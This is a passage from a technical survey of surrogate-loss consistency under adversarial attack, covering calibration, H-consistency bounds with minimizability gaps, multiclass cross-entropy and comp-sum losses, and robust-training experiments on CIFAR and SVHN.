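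The hinge result on the segments is easy to reproduce by hand. No score reaches 1.2, so the hinge risk is 1.2 minus the average margin. The best w therefore points along the average of y·x, which is (0.109, 0.497), 78 degrees from the safe direction. Because the labels are noise-free, the result of Bao and colleagues implies that the hinge loss is calibrated on this distribution, yet minimizing it does not recover the safe direction.

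The paper also reports a ramp loss as calibrated but inconsistent, and that row is unreliable. The appendix by Awasthi and colleagues gives the loss a shift of 0.92, which is calibrated. However, the ramp loss's reported risk on the segments, 0.3454, is half the hinge risk of 0.6907. A shift of 0.2 would give that result, but it is outside the calibrated range.

Bao and colleagues got a more favourable result. They drew 500 training and 500 test points from the relabelled Gaussian classes above and from a cleaner pair with standard deviation 0.1. In each of 20 trials they ran 3,000 steps of gradient descent, rescaling the weights to length 1 after every step. The excess adversarial error of the ramp and sigmoid losses tended to 0 on both data sets. The logistic loss failed on both, and the hinge loss came close to the optimum only on the cleaner one. Awasthi and colleagues had objected that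 the 2020 simulations computed the lowest possible risks wrongly, by assuming that the best w overall is also best at each input. The corrigendum recomputes these risks numerically. A calibrated loss that works on these two data sets may still fail on others.

Their test on handwritten digits is weaker evidence about calibration than it seems. They trained linear classifiers to separate the digit 0 from each other digit, with ε = 0.1, a shift of 0.5 and 50 trials per pair. Averaged over the nine pairs, the adversarial error was 10.3% for the ramp, 11.4% for the hinge, 13.0% for the sigmoid and 28.6% for the logistic loss. They conclude that non-convex losses do better. But a ramp with shift 0.5 is not calibrated at ε = 0.1, and the sigmoid, which is calibrated, did worse than the hinge.

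### Conditions that restore consistency

For plain margin losses, Awasthi and colleagues prove that an H-calibrated loss is consistent on any distribution that meets two conditions. Some function in H must attain the lowest surrogate risk of all measurable functions, and the lowest adversarial error in H must be 0. For linear models, the second condition can be weakened to require only that some linear classifier match the lowest adversarial error of all measurable functions. On the segments, the hinge loss fails the first condition because it would need margins of 1.2 to reach its overall minimum, and unit-norm weights can't produce them. The ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.109 meets it, reaching its minimum of 0 at w = (1, 0).

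In that case, every adversarially misclassified example has a margin of at most ε and therefore a surrogate loss of at least 1 − ε/ρ, so the adversarial error rate is at most the surrogate risk divided by 1 − ε/ρ. With ρ = 0.109 and ε = 0.1, the divisor is 0.083, so a surrogate risk of 0.01 guarantees only that the adversarial error rate is at most 12%.

The paper's version for supremum-based losses requires an adversarial error of 0 and a function in H that minimizes the plain surrogate risk. These conditions are not enough for unit-norm linear models. Let ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.11, give every point the label +1, and put half the data at (0.11, 0.9) and half at (0.11, −0.9). Then w = (1, 0) has a margin of 0.11 everywhere, so its adversarial error and its plain ρ-margin risk are both 0, and the conditions hold. But its supremum-based risk is 0.91, while w = (0, 1) has a risk of 0.5 and an adversarial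 error of 50%. The condition has to concern the supremum-based risk. If some w has a margin of at least ρ + ε on all the data, that risk reaches 0 within the class. Since the risk is never below the adversarial error, driving it to 0 also drives the error to 0.

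## H-consistency bounds for binary adversarial losses

The results that restored consistency for linear models put strong conditions on the distribution. In *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022) drop such conditions and prove inequalities that hold for every function in H and, with a suitable loss, for every distribution. The inequalities contain an extra term, the minimizability gap, which largely determines whether they are useful.

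### The form of the bound

As before, let L₁ be the target loss and L₂ the surrogate, and let R₁*(H) and R₂*(H) be the lowest risks in H. The gap of either loss is

M(H) = R*(H) − E[C*_H(x, η(x))],

the best risk that a single function in H can reach, minus the average risk if one could pick a different function from H at every input. It is never negative. An H-consistency bound then has the form

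R₁(h) − R₁*(H) + M₁(H) ≤ Γ(R₂(h) − R₂*(H) + M₂(H)) for every h in H,

where Γ is a non-decreasing concave function with Γ(0) = 0, such as a multiple of t or √t. The first difference on each side compares h with the best function in H, so a linear model isn't blamed for errors that no linear model can avoid.

Substituting the definition of the gap cancels R₁*(H) on the left side, leaving the average excess conditional risk of h. The right side simplifies in the same way. It is therefore enough to find a Γ for which the inequality holds at each input, since Jensen's inequality extends it to averages. The proof takes no limits, so the bound applies to a model whose training stopped early as well as to an exact minimizer.

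The cancellation also shows a weakness of the bound. The best risk in H drops out, so the inequality compares h with an ideal that may use a different function at each input. If h has excess surrogate risk e, its excess target risk is at most Γ(e + M₂) − M₁, which tends to Γ(M₂) − M₁ as e tends to 0. This limit may be well above 0, and the bound implies H-consistency only when it is 0.

Both gaps are 0 if all the data have the same input, or if one function in H is nearly optimal at almost every input. A loss's gap is also 0 if its best risk in H is 0. Without an adversary, the gaps are always 0 for the class of all measurable functions, and Awasthi and colleagues recover the classical bound of Bartlett and colleagues as a special case.

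### The ρ-margin loss with linear models

The linear class consists of the functions w·x + b with ‖w‖ ≤ W and |b| ≤ B, on inputs of length at most 1, where the norm of w is the dual of the norm that limits the adversary. Unlike the unit-norm models of the previous section, this class contains constant functions.

Take an input with η ≥ 1/2. A function can do badly there in two ways:

- It takes both signs in the ball. Its adversarial error is then 1, which is η above the minimum.
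- It is negative on the whole ball. Its error is then η, which is 2η − 1 above the minimum.

Let s(x) be the largest margin that the class can guarantee throughout the ball, capped at ρ:

s(x) = min(ρ, W · max(‖x‖ − ε, 0) + B).

The lowest conditional risk of the supremum-based ρ-margin loss is 1 − ηs/ρ. A function that takes both signs has conditional risk 1, an excess of ηs/ρ. A function that is negative on the whole ball has an excess of at least (2η − 1)s/ρ. In both cases the excess surrogate risk is at least s/ρ times the excess error. The worst inputs lie within ε of the origin, where weights don't help and s is only min(B, ρ). Averaging gives

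excess adversarial error + M₁ ≤ (ρ / min(B, ρ)) · (excess adversarial ρ-margin risk + M₂).

One-layer ReLU networks are sums of u_j max(w_j·x + b, 0) with Σ_j |u_j| ≤ Λ, ‖w_j‖ ≤ W and |b| ≤ B, and they satisfy the same bound with ΛB in place of B. Setting every w_j to zero can give the constant score ΛB, so a network can achieve at least that margin at any point. No network can score higher than ΛB at the origin, so this factor cannot be improved either.

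The weight bound W doesn't appear in either factor and matters only through the gaps. When the bias bound B is 0, the factor is infinite, because s is close to 0 at inputs barely farther than ε from the origin. The same inputs ruled out uniform calibration for unit-norm linear models. If every input has length at least r, the argument above gives a better factor, with W(r − ε) + B in place of B.

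Awasthi and colleagues prove that the linear factor is the best possible, so Γ cannot be smaller. Their proof uses a distribution on a single input, where both gaps are 0, so it doesn't show how much the gaps add on realistic data.

Once B is at least ρ, s equals ρ everywhere and the factor is 1. The lowest conditional risks of the two losses then agree, and the whole bound reduces to

adversarial error of h ≤ adversarial ρ-margin risk of h.

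This holds for any function because the ρ-margin loss is never below the 0-1 loss. Awasthi and colleagues call such cases trivial, but defend them on the ground that the constant is optimal.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the data lie on a line, half at x = 0.2 with label +1 and half at x = −0.2 with label −1, and let ε = 0.1. The function f(x) = x has an adversarial error of 0. We set ρ = 1 and B = 1, so the factor is 1, and vary W.

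With b = 0 and w = W, both worst margins are 0.1W, so the surrogate risk is 1 − 0.1W for W up to 10. The constant score 1 is right with full margin on one point and wrong on the other, so its risk is 0.5. For W below 5, the constant has the lower surrogate risk. The averaged conditional minima are 0 for both losses, so M₁ is 0 and M₂ is the lowest surrogate risk in the class.

| Weight bound W | Lowest surrogate risk (= M₂) | Adversarial error of a minimizer | Limit from the bound |
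|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0% | 40% |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0% | 20% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

In the first two rows, the bound is exact but unhelpful. Training can fully minimize the surrogate loss and still return a classifier that is wrong half the time, although the class contains a perfect one. From W = 6 on, the surrogate minimizer is perfect, but the bound guarantees a perfect classifier only once the surrogate gap has closed.

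Awasthi and colleagues recommend choosing ρ no larger than B, to get the smallest factor. This rules out some bad choices, such as W = 1, B = 0.1 and ρ = 1, where the factor is 10 and M₂ is 0.1, so the bound allows an error of 100%. But the choice in the first row of the table follows this advice and still fails, because ρ must also be at most 0.1W, the margin that the weights can achieve on this data. With W = 1, B = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the surrogate's minimum is 0 and the bound is exact. Dividing ρ by 10 has the same effect as multiplying W and B by 10, since only the ratios matter.

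So one can always shrink the gap difference by enlarging the class or reducing ρ. In the limit, the ρ-margin risk of a scaled-up function approaches its adversarial error, as in the scaling argument of the previous section. But the loss has slope 1/ρ, and with a finite sample, standard learning guarantees for linear models weaken in proportion to W/ρ.

Conversely, for any fixed W, ρ and B > 0, we can move the two points towards distance ε from the origin until a nearly constant function minimizes the surrogate risk. That function has an excess surrogate risk of 0 but an excess error of 50 percentage points. Hence, for a linear class with bounded weights, even the ρ-margin loss has no useful bound without the gaps. Awasthi and colleagues define an H-consistency bound without gaps, but the theorems they prove include them.

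### Convex and symmetric losses have no such bound

A margin loss is symmetric if φ(α) + φ(−α) is the same for every α, as for the unshifted sigmoid. Awasthi and colleagues prove that supremum-based surrogates built from these losses, or from convex non-increasing ones, have no useful distribution-independent bound. They assume that H contains the zero function and that, for some input, H contains one function that is positive on the whole ball and one that is negative on it. Then every non-decreasing f for which

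excess adversarial error ≤ f(excess surrogate risk)

holds on all distributions is at least 1/2 everywhere. However small the surrogate risk becomes, the guarantee never gets below 50 points.

The proof puts all the probability at that input, with both labels equally likely, as in the earlier example. The zero function then minimizes the surrogate risk, but its adversarial error is 1/2 above the best possible, so f(0) ≥ 1/2. Since f is non-decreasing, f(t) ≥ 1/2 for all t ≥ 0.

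This result uses the strict convention for a score of 0. For linear models, it also holds under the other convention if the input is at the origin, because the shrinking functions c w·x from the earlier counterexample then have an error of 1 while their surrogate risk tends to its minimum. In that case, every valid bound is at least 1/2 for all positive arguments.

The minimizability gaps are zero for a distribution on a single input, so adding them to the inequality would not make the bound hold for these losses. The ρ-margin loss avoids the problem because a function that takes both signs within the perturbation ball has a risk of 1 on this distribution, while the minimum is 1/2 if B ≥ ρ.

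### Bounds under a noise condition

The counterexample needs an input whose labels are equally likely. Suppose instead that η(x) is at least β away from 1/2 at almost every input (Massart's condition). For a linear class, a function that takes both signs in the ball has an excess conditional hinge risk of at least |2η − 1| · min(B, 1), and its excess error is max(η, 1 − η). The ratio of the two is worst at the noisiest inputs allowed, where η = 1/2 ± β. Hence for the supremum-based hinge loss

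excess adversarial error + M₁ ≤ ((1 + 2β) / (4β · min(B, 1))) · (excess adversarial hinge risk + M₂).

For the sigmoid loss 1 − tanh(kα), tanh(kB) replaces min(B, 1). For one-layer networks, ΛB again replaces B. When B ≥ 1, the hinge factor is 1 for noise-free labels, 1.5 for β = 1/4 and 25.5 for β = 0.01.

The factors 1.5 and 25.5 appeared earlier as lower limits on the constant in Frank's hinge bound. That bound requires the labels to stay away from a tie after an optimal attack. The condition here is weaker and far easier to meet because it concerns only the original data, and the gaps account for the difference.

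This explains how the bound can hold even where convex losses are inconsistent. The earlier distribution, with label probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 on either side of 0, satisfies the noise condition with β = 1/4, yet convex losses are inconsistent on it at every radius. For ε = 0.1 and all measurable functions, the best adversarial hinge risk is 0.65 and its averaged conditional minimum is 0.5, so M₂ is 0.15. The best adversarial error is 32.5% and the ordinary Bayes error is 25%, so M₁ is 0.075. At zero excess hinge risk, the bound still allows an excess error of 1.5 × 0.15 − 0.075 = 0.15. The fine stripes in the earlier example have an excess error of 0.075, which satisfies the bound even though the loss is inconsistent.

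Awasthi and colleagues also tested the bounds in a simulation with ten million samples, ε = 0.1 and noise-free labels. Seven eighths of the data had label −1 and lay to the left of 0.1, approaching it as the spread shrank. The rest lay at 1 with label −1 or at −1 with label +1. For the function −5x, the adversarial error and the risks of the hinge, sigmoid and ρ-margin surrogates converged to the same value as the spread went to 0. In that limit, the function misclassifies 87.5% of the data under attack. With noise-free labels and a large B, the bounds reduce to "error ≤ surrogate risk", so the simulation confirms that the constant can't be improved, but it isn't evidence that the bounds help find a good classifier.

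### How large the gaps are

For the adversarial 0-1 loss over all measurable functions, M₁ is the best adversarial error minus the ordinary Bayes error, which is the unavoidable increase in error due to the attack. For the earlier pair of Gaussian classes with means 0 and 2, the ordinary Bayes error is 15.9%, and M₁ is 15 percentage points at ε = 0.5 and 30 at ε = 0.9. M₁ is positive whenever the attack raises the lowest achievable error, as it normally does.

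Large gaps don't weaken the bound if they cancel. Over all measurable functions, the ρ-margin loss has the same best adversarial risk and the same conditional minima as the 0-1 loss, so M₁ = M₂. The bound then becomes the direct bound of Frank and Niles-Weed, in which the excess error is at most the excess surrogate risk. The gaps for the hinge loss don't cancel. The next table gives both gaps over all measurable functions, and compares the excess error that the bound still allows at zero excess surrogate risk with the largest limit of the excess error along a minimizing sequence.

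| Distribution | Loss | M₁ | M₂ | Allowed by the bound | Largest actual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points at distance ε, opposite labels, weights 60% and 40% | Hinge | 0.4 | 0.8 | 40 points | 0 |
| The same with equal weights | Hinge | 0.5 | 1 | 50 points | 50 points |
| Label probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, ε = 0.1 | Hinge | 0.075 | 0.15 | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| Any | ρ-margin | equal to M₂ | equal to M₁ | 0 | 0 |

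In the first row the hinge loss is consistent, but the bound doesn't show this. It barely distinguishes the 60–40 problem from the tied one, because both have certain labels at each original input. Frank's bounds do distinguish them, because they take the conditional minima on the optimally attacked data, where no gap remains, but they do not directly cover a restricted H.

The size of the gap is unknown for real data because computing it requires η at every input and the best risk in H. Awasthi and colleagues write that "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize" it. The surrogate risk of any trained model in H bounds the surrogate gap from above, since conditional minima are never negative. When labels are noise-free and the factor is 1, this only leads back to the inequality between error and surrogate risk.

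### The case for keeping the gap

The best argument for these bounds is that they improve on the alternative, which is to start from a bound over all measurable functions and add the approximation error, the amount by which the best risk in H exceeds the best risk overall. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) points out that the minimizability gap is at most the approximation error and generally smaller. The difference comes from inputs where H cannot reach the ideal score. For example, without an adversary, a linear class with B = 0.5 can't get the hinge loss below 0.5 at the origin, even if the label there is certain. The approximation error includes that 0.5, but the gap doesn't, because it only compares functions in H with each other.

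Under attack, this comparison fails as it stands. It relies on the best overall risk being the average of the unrestricted conditional minima, which is true for ordinary losses and false for adversarial ones. If H contains all measurable functions, the approximation error is 0 by definition, yet the two-point example has a hinge gap of 0.8. What remains true is

M₂(H) ≤ approximation error of H + M₂(all measurable functions).

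The adversary causes the last term, and enlarging the hypothesis class does not remove it. The term is harmless for the ρ-margin loss, because the target's gap offsets it, but not for the hinge loss.

Awasthi and colleagues point out that a bound within H can be combined with an estimate of how close training on samples gets to the best surrogate risk in H, a gap that learning theory usually controls. This makes the bounds useful for comparing losses on a fixed class, provided one compares Γ(M₂) − M₁ as well as Γ.

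Zhong's 2025 dissertation, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, restates the binary adversarial theorems without sharpening their main constants. Its appendix contains a slightly stronger form of the noise bound, which helps when the right-hand side is large. For β = 1/4, B ≥ 1 and an excess hinge risk plus gap of 0.8, the linear version gives a vacuous bound of 1.2 on the excess error plus M₁, while the stronger form gives 0.9. The dissertation also shows that, without an adversary, smooth margin losses all have the same square-root rate near zero, so the main difference between them is the minimizability gap.

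## More than two classes: cross-entropy and comp-sum losses

The theory so far covers two classes, but most image classifiers choose among ten or more and train on cross-entropy. Surrogates can be built in more ways when there are several classes, and some convex ones are not consistent even without an adversary.

### Margins and four families of losses

With k classes, the learner picks a score h_y(x) for every label y and predicts the label with the highest score. The margin of label y at x is its score minus the highest score of any other label. The adversarial 0-1 loss at (x, y) is 1 if the margin of y is 0 or less at some point within ε of x, and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as an error. With two labels, the margin is y f(x), where f = h₊₁ − h₋₁, and the definition agrees with the earlier one.

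A margin loss φ can compare the true label with its rivals in several ways:

| Family | Loss at (x, y) |
|---|---|
| Max loss | φ(margin of y) |
| Sum loss | sum of φ(h_y − h_z) over all other labels z |
| Constrained loss | sum of φ(−h_z) over all other labels z, where the k scores must add up to 0 |
| Comp-sum loss | Ψ(sum of φ(h_y − h_z) over all other labels z), with Ψ increasing and concave |

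The first three come from multiclass support vector machines. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, introduced the name comp-sum, because the loss composes Ψ with a sum. They take φ(u) = e^(−u) and a family of functions Ψ with a parameter τ ≥ 0:

Ψ_τ(u) = ((1 + u)^(1−τ) − 1) / (1 − τ), and Ψ₁(u) = log(1 + u).

Neural networks usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax, p_y = e^(h_y) / Σ_z e^(h_z), where z runs over all labels. Dividing by e^(h_y) shows that 1/p_y equals 1 plus the sum of e^(h_z − h_y) over the other labels, which is exactly the 1 + u in Ψ_τ. The comp-sum loss is therefore

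(1 − p_y^(τ−1)) / (τ − 1), and −log p_y when τ = 1.

Setting τ = 1 gives cross-entropy, and values between 1 and 2 give the generalized cross-entropy. Setting τ = 2 gives 1 − p_y, known as the mean absolute error, and τ = 0 gives the sum loss with exponential φ. With two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss and the mean absolute error is the sigmoid loss.

### Results without an attack

Max losses with a convex φ fail even on clean data when k > 2. Suppose labels 1 and 2 each have probability 1/2 at an input and label 3 never occurs. The margins of labels 1 and 2 sum to at most 0, so by convexity the expected loss is at least φ(0). The scores (0, 0, 0.01) have an expected loss of φ(−0.01), which is almost as low, but they predict label 3, which is always wrong. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* proves that no bound for such a loss can guarantee an excess error below 1/2. For the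 sum loss with the hinge, the corresponding limit is 1/6.

Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem. Mao and colleagues prove that, for classes H whose scores can take any value, the excess error plus its minimizability gap is at most √(2e), where e is the excess cross-entropy risk plus its gap. For the mean absolute error the bound is linear, k·e, but the factor k makes it weak when there are many classes. They also trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network, with five values of τ:

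| τ | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.4% | 57.9% |
| 0.5 | 90.3% | 65.5% |
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 92.6% | 70.9% |
| 1.5 | 92.0% | 69.9% |
| 2 (mean absolute error) | 90.4% | 9.0% |

Mao and colleagues use their bounds to explain the peak at τ = 1. For noise-free labels, their upper limit on the minimizability gap falls as τ grows, but above τ = 1 the constant in the bound grows with k. They also report that the mean absolute error is hard to optimize, which is probably the better explanation of the 9%. If the network gives the true label probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to that label's score has size p^(τ−1)(1 − p). An untrained network with 100 classes has p of about 0.01, so the slope is about 0.99 for cross-entropy and 0.0099 for the mean absolute error.

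### Three equally likely labels under attack

Suppose three labels are equally likely at every input and the data are spread over a ball of radius ε, so the adversary can move any input to the centre. A classifier that always predicts the same label has an adversarial error of 2/3, and no classifier does better.

Let the scores be (δ, 0, 0) at the centre and (0, δ, 0) everywhere else, for some small δ > 0. The adversary leaves inputs with label 1 where they are, since label 2 has the highest score there, and moves inputs with label 2 to the centre, where label 1 has the highest score. Label 3 never has the highest score, so the adversarial error is 1.

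In each case the softmax probability of the true label falls to 1/(2 + e^δ), so the adversarial cross-entropy risk is log(2 + e^δ). No function can get below log 3, because the three probabilities add up to 1 and −log is convex. As δ shrinks, the risk therefore tends to its minimum while the error stays at 1. For δ = 0.01:

| Loss | Risk of the mixed scores | Smallest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.102 | 1.099 |
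| Generalized cross-entropy, τ = 1.5 | 0.847 | 0.845 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.668 | 0.667 |
| Comp-sum loss, τ = 3 | 0.445 | 0.333 |
| Max loss with the ρ-margin function | 1 | 0.667 |
| Adversarial error | 1 | 0.667 |

Adversarial cross-entropy is therefore inconsistent for some distributions, and so is every comp-sum loss with τ ≤ 2, because equal scores are optimal for all of them when the labels tie. The problem also occurs with linear models. If all the data lie at the origin and the scores are δ w_y·x, with three weight vectors at 120 degrees to one another, the adversary can cause a misclassification whatever the true label is.

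The published negative results are narrower than this. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* shows that the adversarial max, sum and constrained losses with a convex φ admit no bound below 50 points, but its theorem covers only k = 2. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2023) states that adversarial cross-entropy lacks H-consistency, relying on a binary result that Awasthi and colleagues proved in 2021. A failure at k = 2 is enough to refute a guarantee for all k, and the three-label example shows that the loss still fails with a third label. If only two of the k labels occur, and they are equally likely, the excess error rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

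The row for τ = 3 is more surprising because this relative of cross-entropy is adversarially consistent for two classes but nearly impossible to train from scratch with many. With two labels, the loss (1 − p^(τ−1))/(τ − 1) satisfies the condition of Frank and Niles-Weed, C*(1/2) < φ(0), exactly when τ > 2. With many classes, training from scratch is difficult because the slope at p = 0.01 and τ = 3 is only 0.0001.

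When some classifier has an adversarial error of 0 on the data, the logistic loss's guarantee also holds for cross-entropy with any number of classes. If another label scores at least as high as the true one, the softmax probability of the true label is at most 1/2 and its loss is at least log 2, so the adversarial error is again at most 1/log 2 (about 1.44) times the surrogate risk.

### Bounds for the ρ-margin versions

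Replacing the exponential or hinge function with the ρ-margin function gives every family an H-consistency bound that includes the two minimizability gaps. For the first three families, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* gives the bounds, which go back to a 2022 paper by Awasthi and colleagues. Mao and colleagues give the bound for the fourth. Each bound requires H to be symmetric, meaning that the same set of score functions is available for every label.

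| Adversarial loss with the ρ-margin function | Constant | What H must also contain, for every input |
|---|---|---|
| Max | max(1, ρ/s) | nothing more; s is the margin that H can guarantee throughout any ball where it can guarantee one at all |
| Sum | 1 | a function that keeps all k scores at least ρ apart, in the same order, throughout the ball |
| Constrained | 1 | a function that keeps every score except that of the likeliest label at or below −ρ |
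| Comp-sum | 1/Ψ_τ(1) | the same as for the sum loss |

The condition for the sum loss becomes harder to satisfy as k grows. A linear model with biases between −B and B can guarantee a margin of 2B at any input by using only its biases. Near the origin, where the weights have little effect, the model can keep all k scores ρ apart only if (k − 1)ρ ≤ 2B. With 100 classes, ρ can be at most about B/50, and a small ρ makes the loss steep and hard to optimize.

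Mao and colleagues print the comp-sum constant as Ψ_τ(1), but it should be the reciprocal, 1/Ψ_τ(1). Suppose τ = 1 and there is one input, which always has label 1. A function that ranks label 1 second, with every lower-ranked label at least ρ below it, has an excess error of 1 and a loss of log 2, about 0.69, where the minimum is 0. The printed bound would then give 1 ≤ 0.69 × 0.69 = 0.48, which is false. With the constant 1/0.69, it gives 1 ≤ 1.

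A short argument shows that the corrected constant works. Number the labels at an input so that p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ p_k. If j other labels match or beat the true label at some point of the ball, the loss is at least Ψ_τ(j). The best function therefore ranks the labels by probability and has an expected loss of p₂Ψ_τ(1) + p₃Ψ_τ(2) + …. There are two ways to do worse than the best classifier:

- A function that predicts label j throughout the ball ranks it above j − 1 likelier labels, which adds at least (p₁ − p_j)Ψ_τ(1) to the expected loss. Its excess error is p₁ − p_j.
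- If the adversary can change the prediction, even the label that the function predicts at x costs at least Ψ_τ(1). The expected loss is then at least p₁Ψ_τ(1) above the minimum, and the excess error is p₁.

Either way, the excess error is at most 1/Ψ_τ(1) times the excess loss. The constant is 1 for τ = 0, 1.44 for τ = 1 and 2 for τ = 2.

### Where the gaps cancel

As in the binary case, the gaps decide how much these bounds are worth. Put three inputs within ε of a common point, give them labels 1, 2 and 3 with certainty, and give them 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. Only one label can win at the common point, so the best adversarial error is 50%. At zero excess surrogate risk, the bounds over all measurable functions still allow the following:

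| Loss with the ρ-margin function | Gap of the 0-1 loss | Gap of the surrogate | Excess error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.7 | 20 points |
| Comp-sum, τ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 12 points |

Minimizing any of the three losses gives the best classifier here, because reaching the lowest risk requires ranking the labels by weight. The sum and comp-sum bounds are loose because these losses also penalize errors in the order of the labels below the top one. Mao and colleagues write that the gaps "actually equal to zero in most common cases", but with an adversary this fails whenever the attack raises the best achievable error.

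Awasthi and colleagues defend the assumption of zero gaps by showing that a network trained on the training and test images together can reach 100% adversarial accuracy. This suggests that images of different classes in these datasets are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist. It is weaker evidence about the distribution the images come from, since a large enough network can fit any finite set whose perturbation balls don't overlap.

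For the max loss, the gaps cancel on every distribution, and the direct bound that Frank and Niles-Weed proved for two classes carries over without a minimax theorem. If a classifier gives its predicted label the score ρ and every other label the score 0, its adversarial ρ-margin loss equals its adversarial 0-1 loss, so the smallest surrogate risk is no higher than the smallest adversarial error. The excess adversarial error is therefore at most the excess surrogate risk for any number of classes.

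At least one multiclass loss is adversarially consistent over all measurable functions, although Frank called the multiclass question open in 2024. There is still no known criterion like C*(1/2) < φ(0) for deciding which other multiclass losses are consistent, and no known description of the distributions on which cross-entropy is consistent. The uniqueness theorem and Frank's later risk bounds both assume two classes.

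A minimax theorem is the natural first step, since the binary proofs compare a function with an optimal attack. With k classes, the adversary can bring together points from up to k classes at once, as in the example with three inputs. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) develops a duality theory for this case, with classifiers that output a probability for every label. The duality resembles multimarginal optimal transport, which matches several distributions at once at the lowest total cost. It yields lower bounds on the risk of every classifier, as D(Q) did for two labels. A consistency proof would also have to show that near-minimizers keep their top two scores apart on the attacked data, which fails for cross-entropy at a tie.

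### From the ρ-margin loss to a trainable objective

The ρ-margin function has vanishing gradients, so Mao and colleagues derive an upper bound on the comp-sum version that is easier to train. Let Δ(x) be the list of the k − 1 differences between the true label's score and each other score at x.

1. The worst loss in the ball is the loss at x plus the increase that the adversary can cause. The slope of Ψ_τ is (1 + u)^(−τ), which is at most 1, so this increase is at most the increase in the sum of the ρ-margin terms.
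2. Each term has a slope of at most 1/ρ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum increases by at most √(k − 1)/ρ times the Euclidean length of Δ(x′) − Δ(x).
3. The ρ-margin function never exceeds e^(−u/ρ), so the loss at x is at most the ordinary comp-sum loss with all scores divided by ρ.

The result is the smooth adversarial comp-sum loss,

(comp-sum loss of h/ρ at x) + ν · sup ‖Δ(x′) − Δ(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

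for any ν ≥ √(k − 1)/ρ. With τ = 1, it is cross-entropy on the unperturbed input plus a penalty for how far an attack can shift the score differences. Projected gradient descent approximates the supremum, as in ordinary adversarial training.

This loss is never below the ρ-margin version, so it inherits a guarantee, but a weaker one than it seems. The inequality compares the smooth risk of h with the best ρ-margin risk in H, not with the best smooth risk, so the right-hand side can stay large even when training drives the smooth loss to its minimum.

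The three tied labels show that this matters. The smooth loss with τ = 1 is never below cross-entropy, so its minimum is log 3. The mixed scores (δ, 0, 0) and (0, δ, 0) approach that minimum, since the penalty shrinks with δ, and their adversarial error is still 1. The smooth loss is thus no more consistent for every distribution than adversarial cross-entropy is. If the labels are noise-free, the guarantee reduces to

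adversarial error ≤ smooth risk / Ψ_τ(1),

which is informative when the smooth risk can get close to 0.

Awasthi and colleagues use the same construction for the max, sum and constrained losses, and train models with the sum loss. Their bound for the adversarial sum loss has constant 1 and holds for any Lipschitz φ that decreases from 1 at margin u = 0 to 0 at u = ρ, including the ρ-margin function. For training, they replace φ with a smooth convex upper bound, either log₂(1 + e^(−u/ρ)) or e^(−u/ρ).

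They require only that ν is at least the Lipschitz constant of φ, which isn't enough for several classes. With three classes, suppose that the true label's score exceeds each of the other two by ρ and an attack reduces both margins to 0. The ρ-margin sum loss rises from 0 to 2, but with ν = 1/ρ the penalty is only √2. The factor √(k − 1) in the derivation by Mao and colleagues raises the penalty to 2.

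### The image experiments

Both groups compared their losses with TRADES, which uses cross-entropy plus a penalty for changes in the predicted probabilities. They used the same Wide ResNets and closely followed a tuned 2020 setup by Gowal and colleagues, without extra or generated images. The adversary could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Robust accuracy in the table is the average accuracy over three training runs under AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks.

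| Data set and network | TRADES, clean / robust | Smooth sum loss, clean / robust | Smooth comp-sum loss, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.3% / 55.2% | 86.1% / 55.7% | 84.5% / 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.2% / 56.7% | 86.7% / 57.1% | 85.6% / 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.3% / 57.1% | 86.6% / 57.5% | 86.2% / 57.8% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.6% / 29.9% | 62.3% / 30.6% | 63.1% / 31.1% |
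| SVHN (house numbers), WRN-34-20 | 93.0% / 57.8% | 94.3% / 58.1% | 94.0% / 58.1% |

The new losses do better in every comparison, but their gains in robust accuracy under AutoAttack are small, between 0.2 and 1.1 points. On SVHN the gains are about as large as the spread between runs. Under a weaker attack, 40 steps of projected gradient descent, the gains are between 1.1 and 2.7 points, so part of that advantage comes from images on which the weaker attack fails and AutoAttack succeeds. The gains in clean accuracy, up to 2.5 points, are clearer.

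The experiments provide little evidence about the consistency theory. Mao and colleagues set ρ = ν = 1, but their derivation requires ν ≥ 3 for ten classes and ν ≥ 9.9 for a hundred, so the guarantee doesn't cover the networks they trained. Awasthi and colleagues squared the length in the penalty, which also changes the loss. Mao and colleagues used τ = 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and found similar results for other common values, including τ = 1, which gives cross-entropy. Both methods penalize score differences, and this penalty is a likelier source of the improvement than consistency.

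These were records in 2023 for training without additional images. The 71% that Frank cited a year later for CIFAR-10 is much higher, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the rise came from better losses and how much from more data.

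## What the TRADES bound guarantees

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) proved an upper bound on the adversarial error and turned it into a training objective, TRADES, which is the baseline in both sets of image experiments. They did this before anyone had shown a loss to be adversarially consistent. The bound is correct, but it compares the adversarial error with the best error achievable without an attack, so it can't show that training has found the best robust classifier.

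### Ordinary error plus boundary error

An adversary wins at an input x in one of two ways. Either the classifier is already wrong at x, or it is right at x but wrong somewhere else in the ball. Hence

adversarial error = ordinary error + boundary error,

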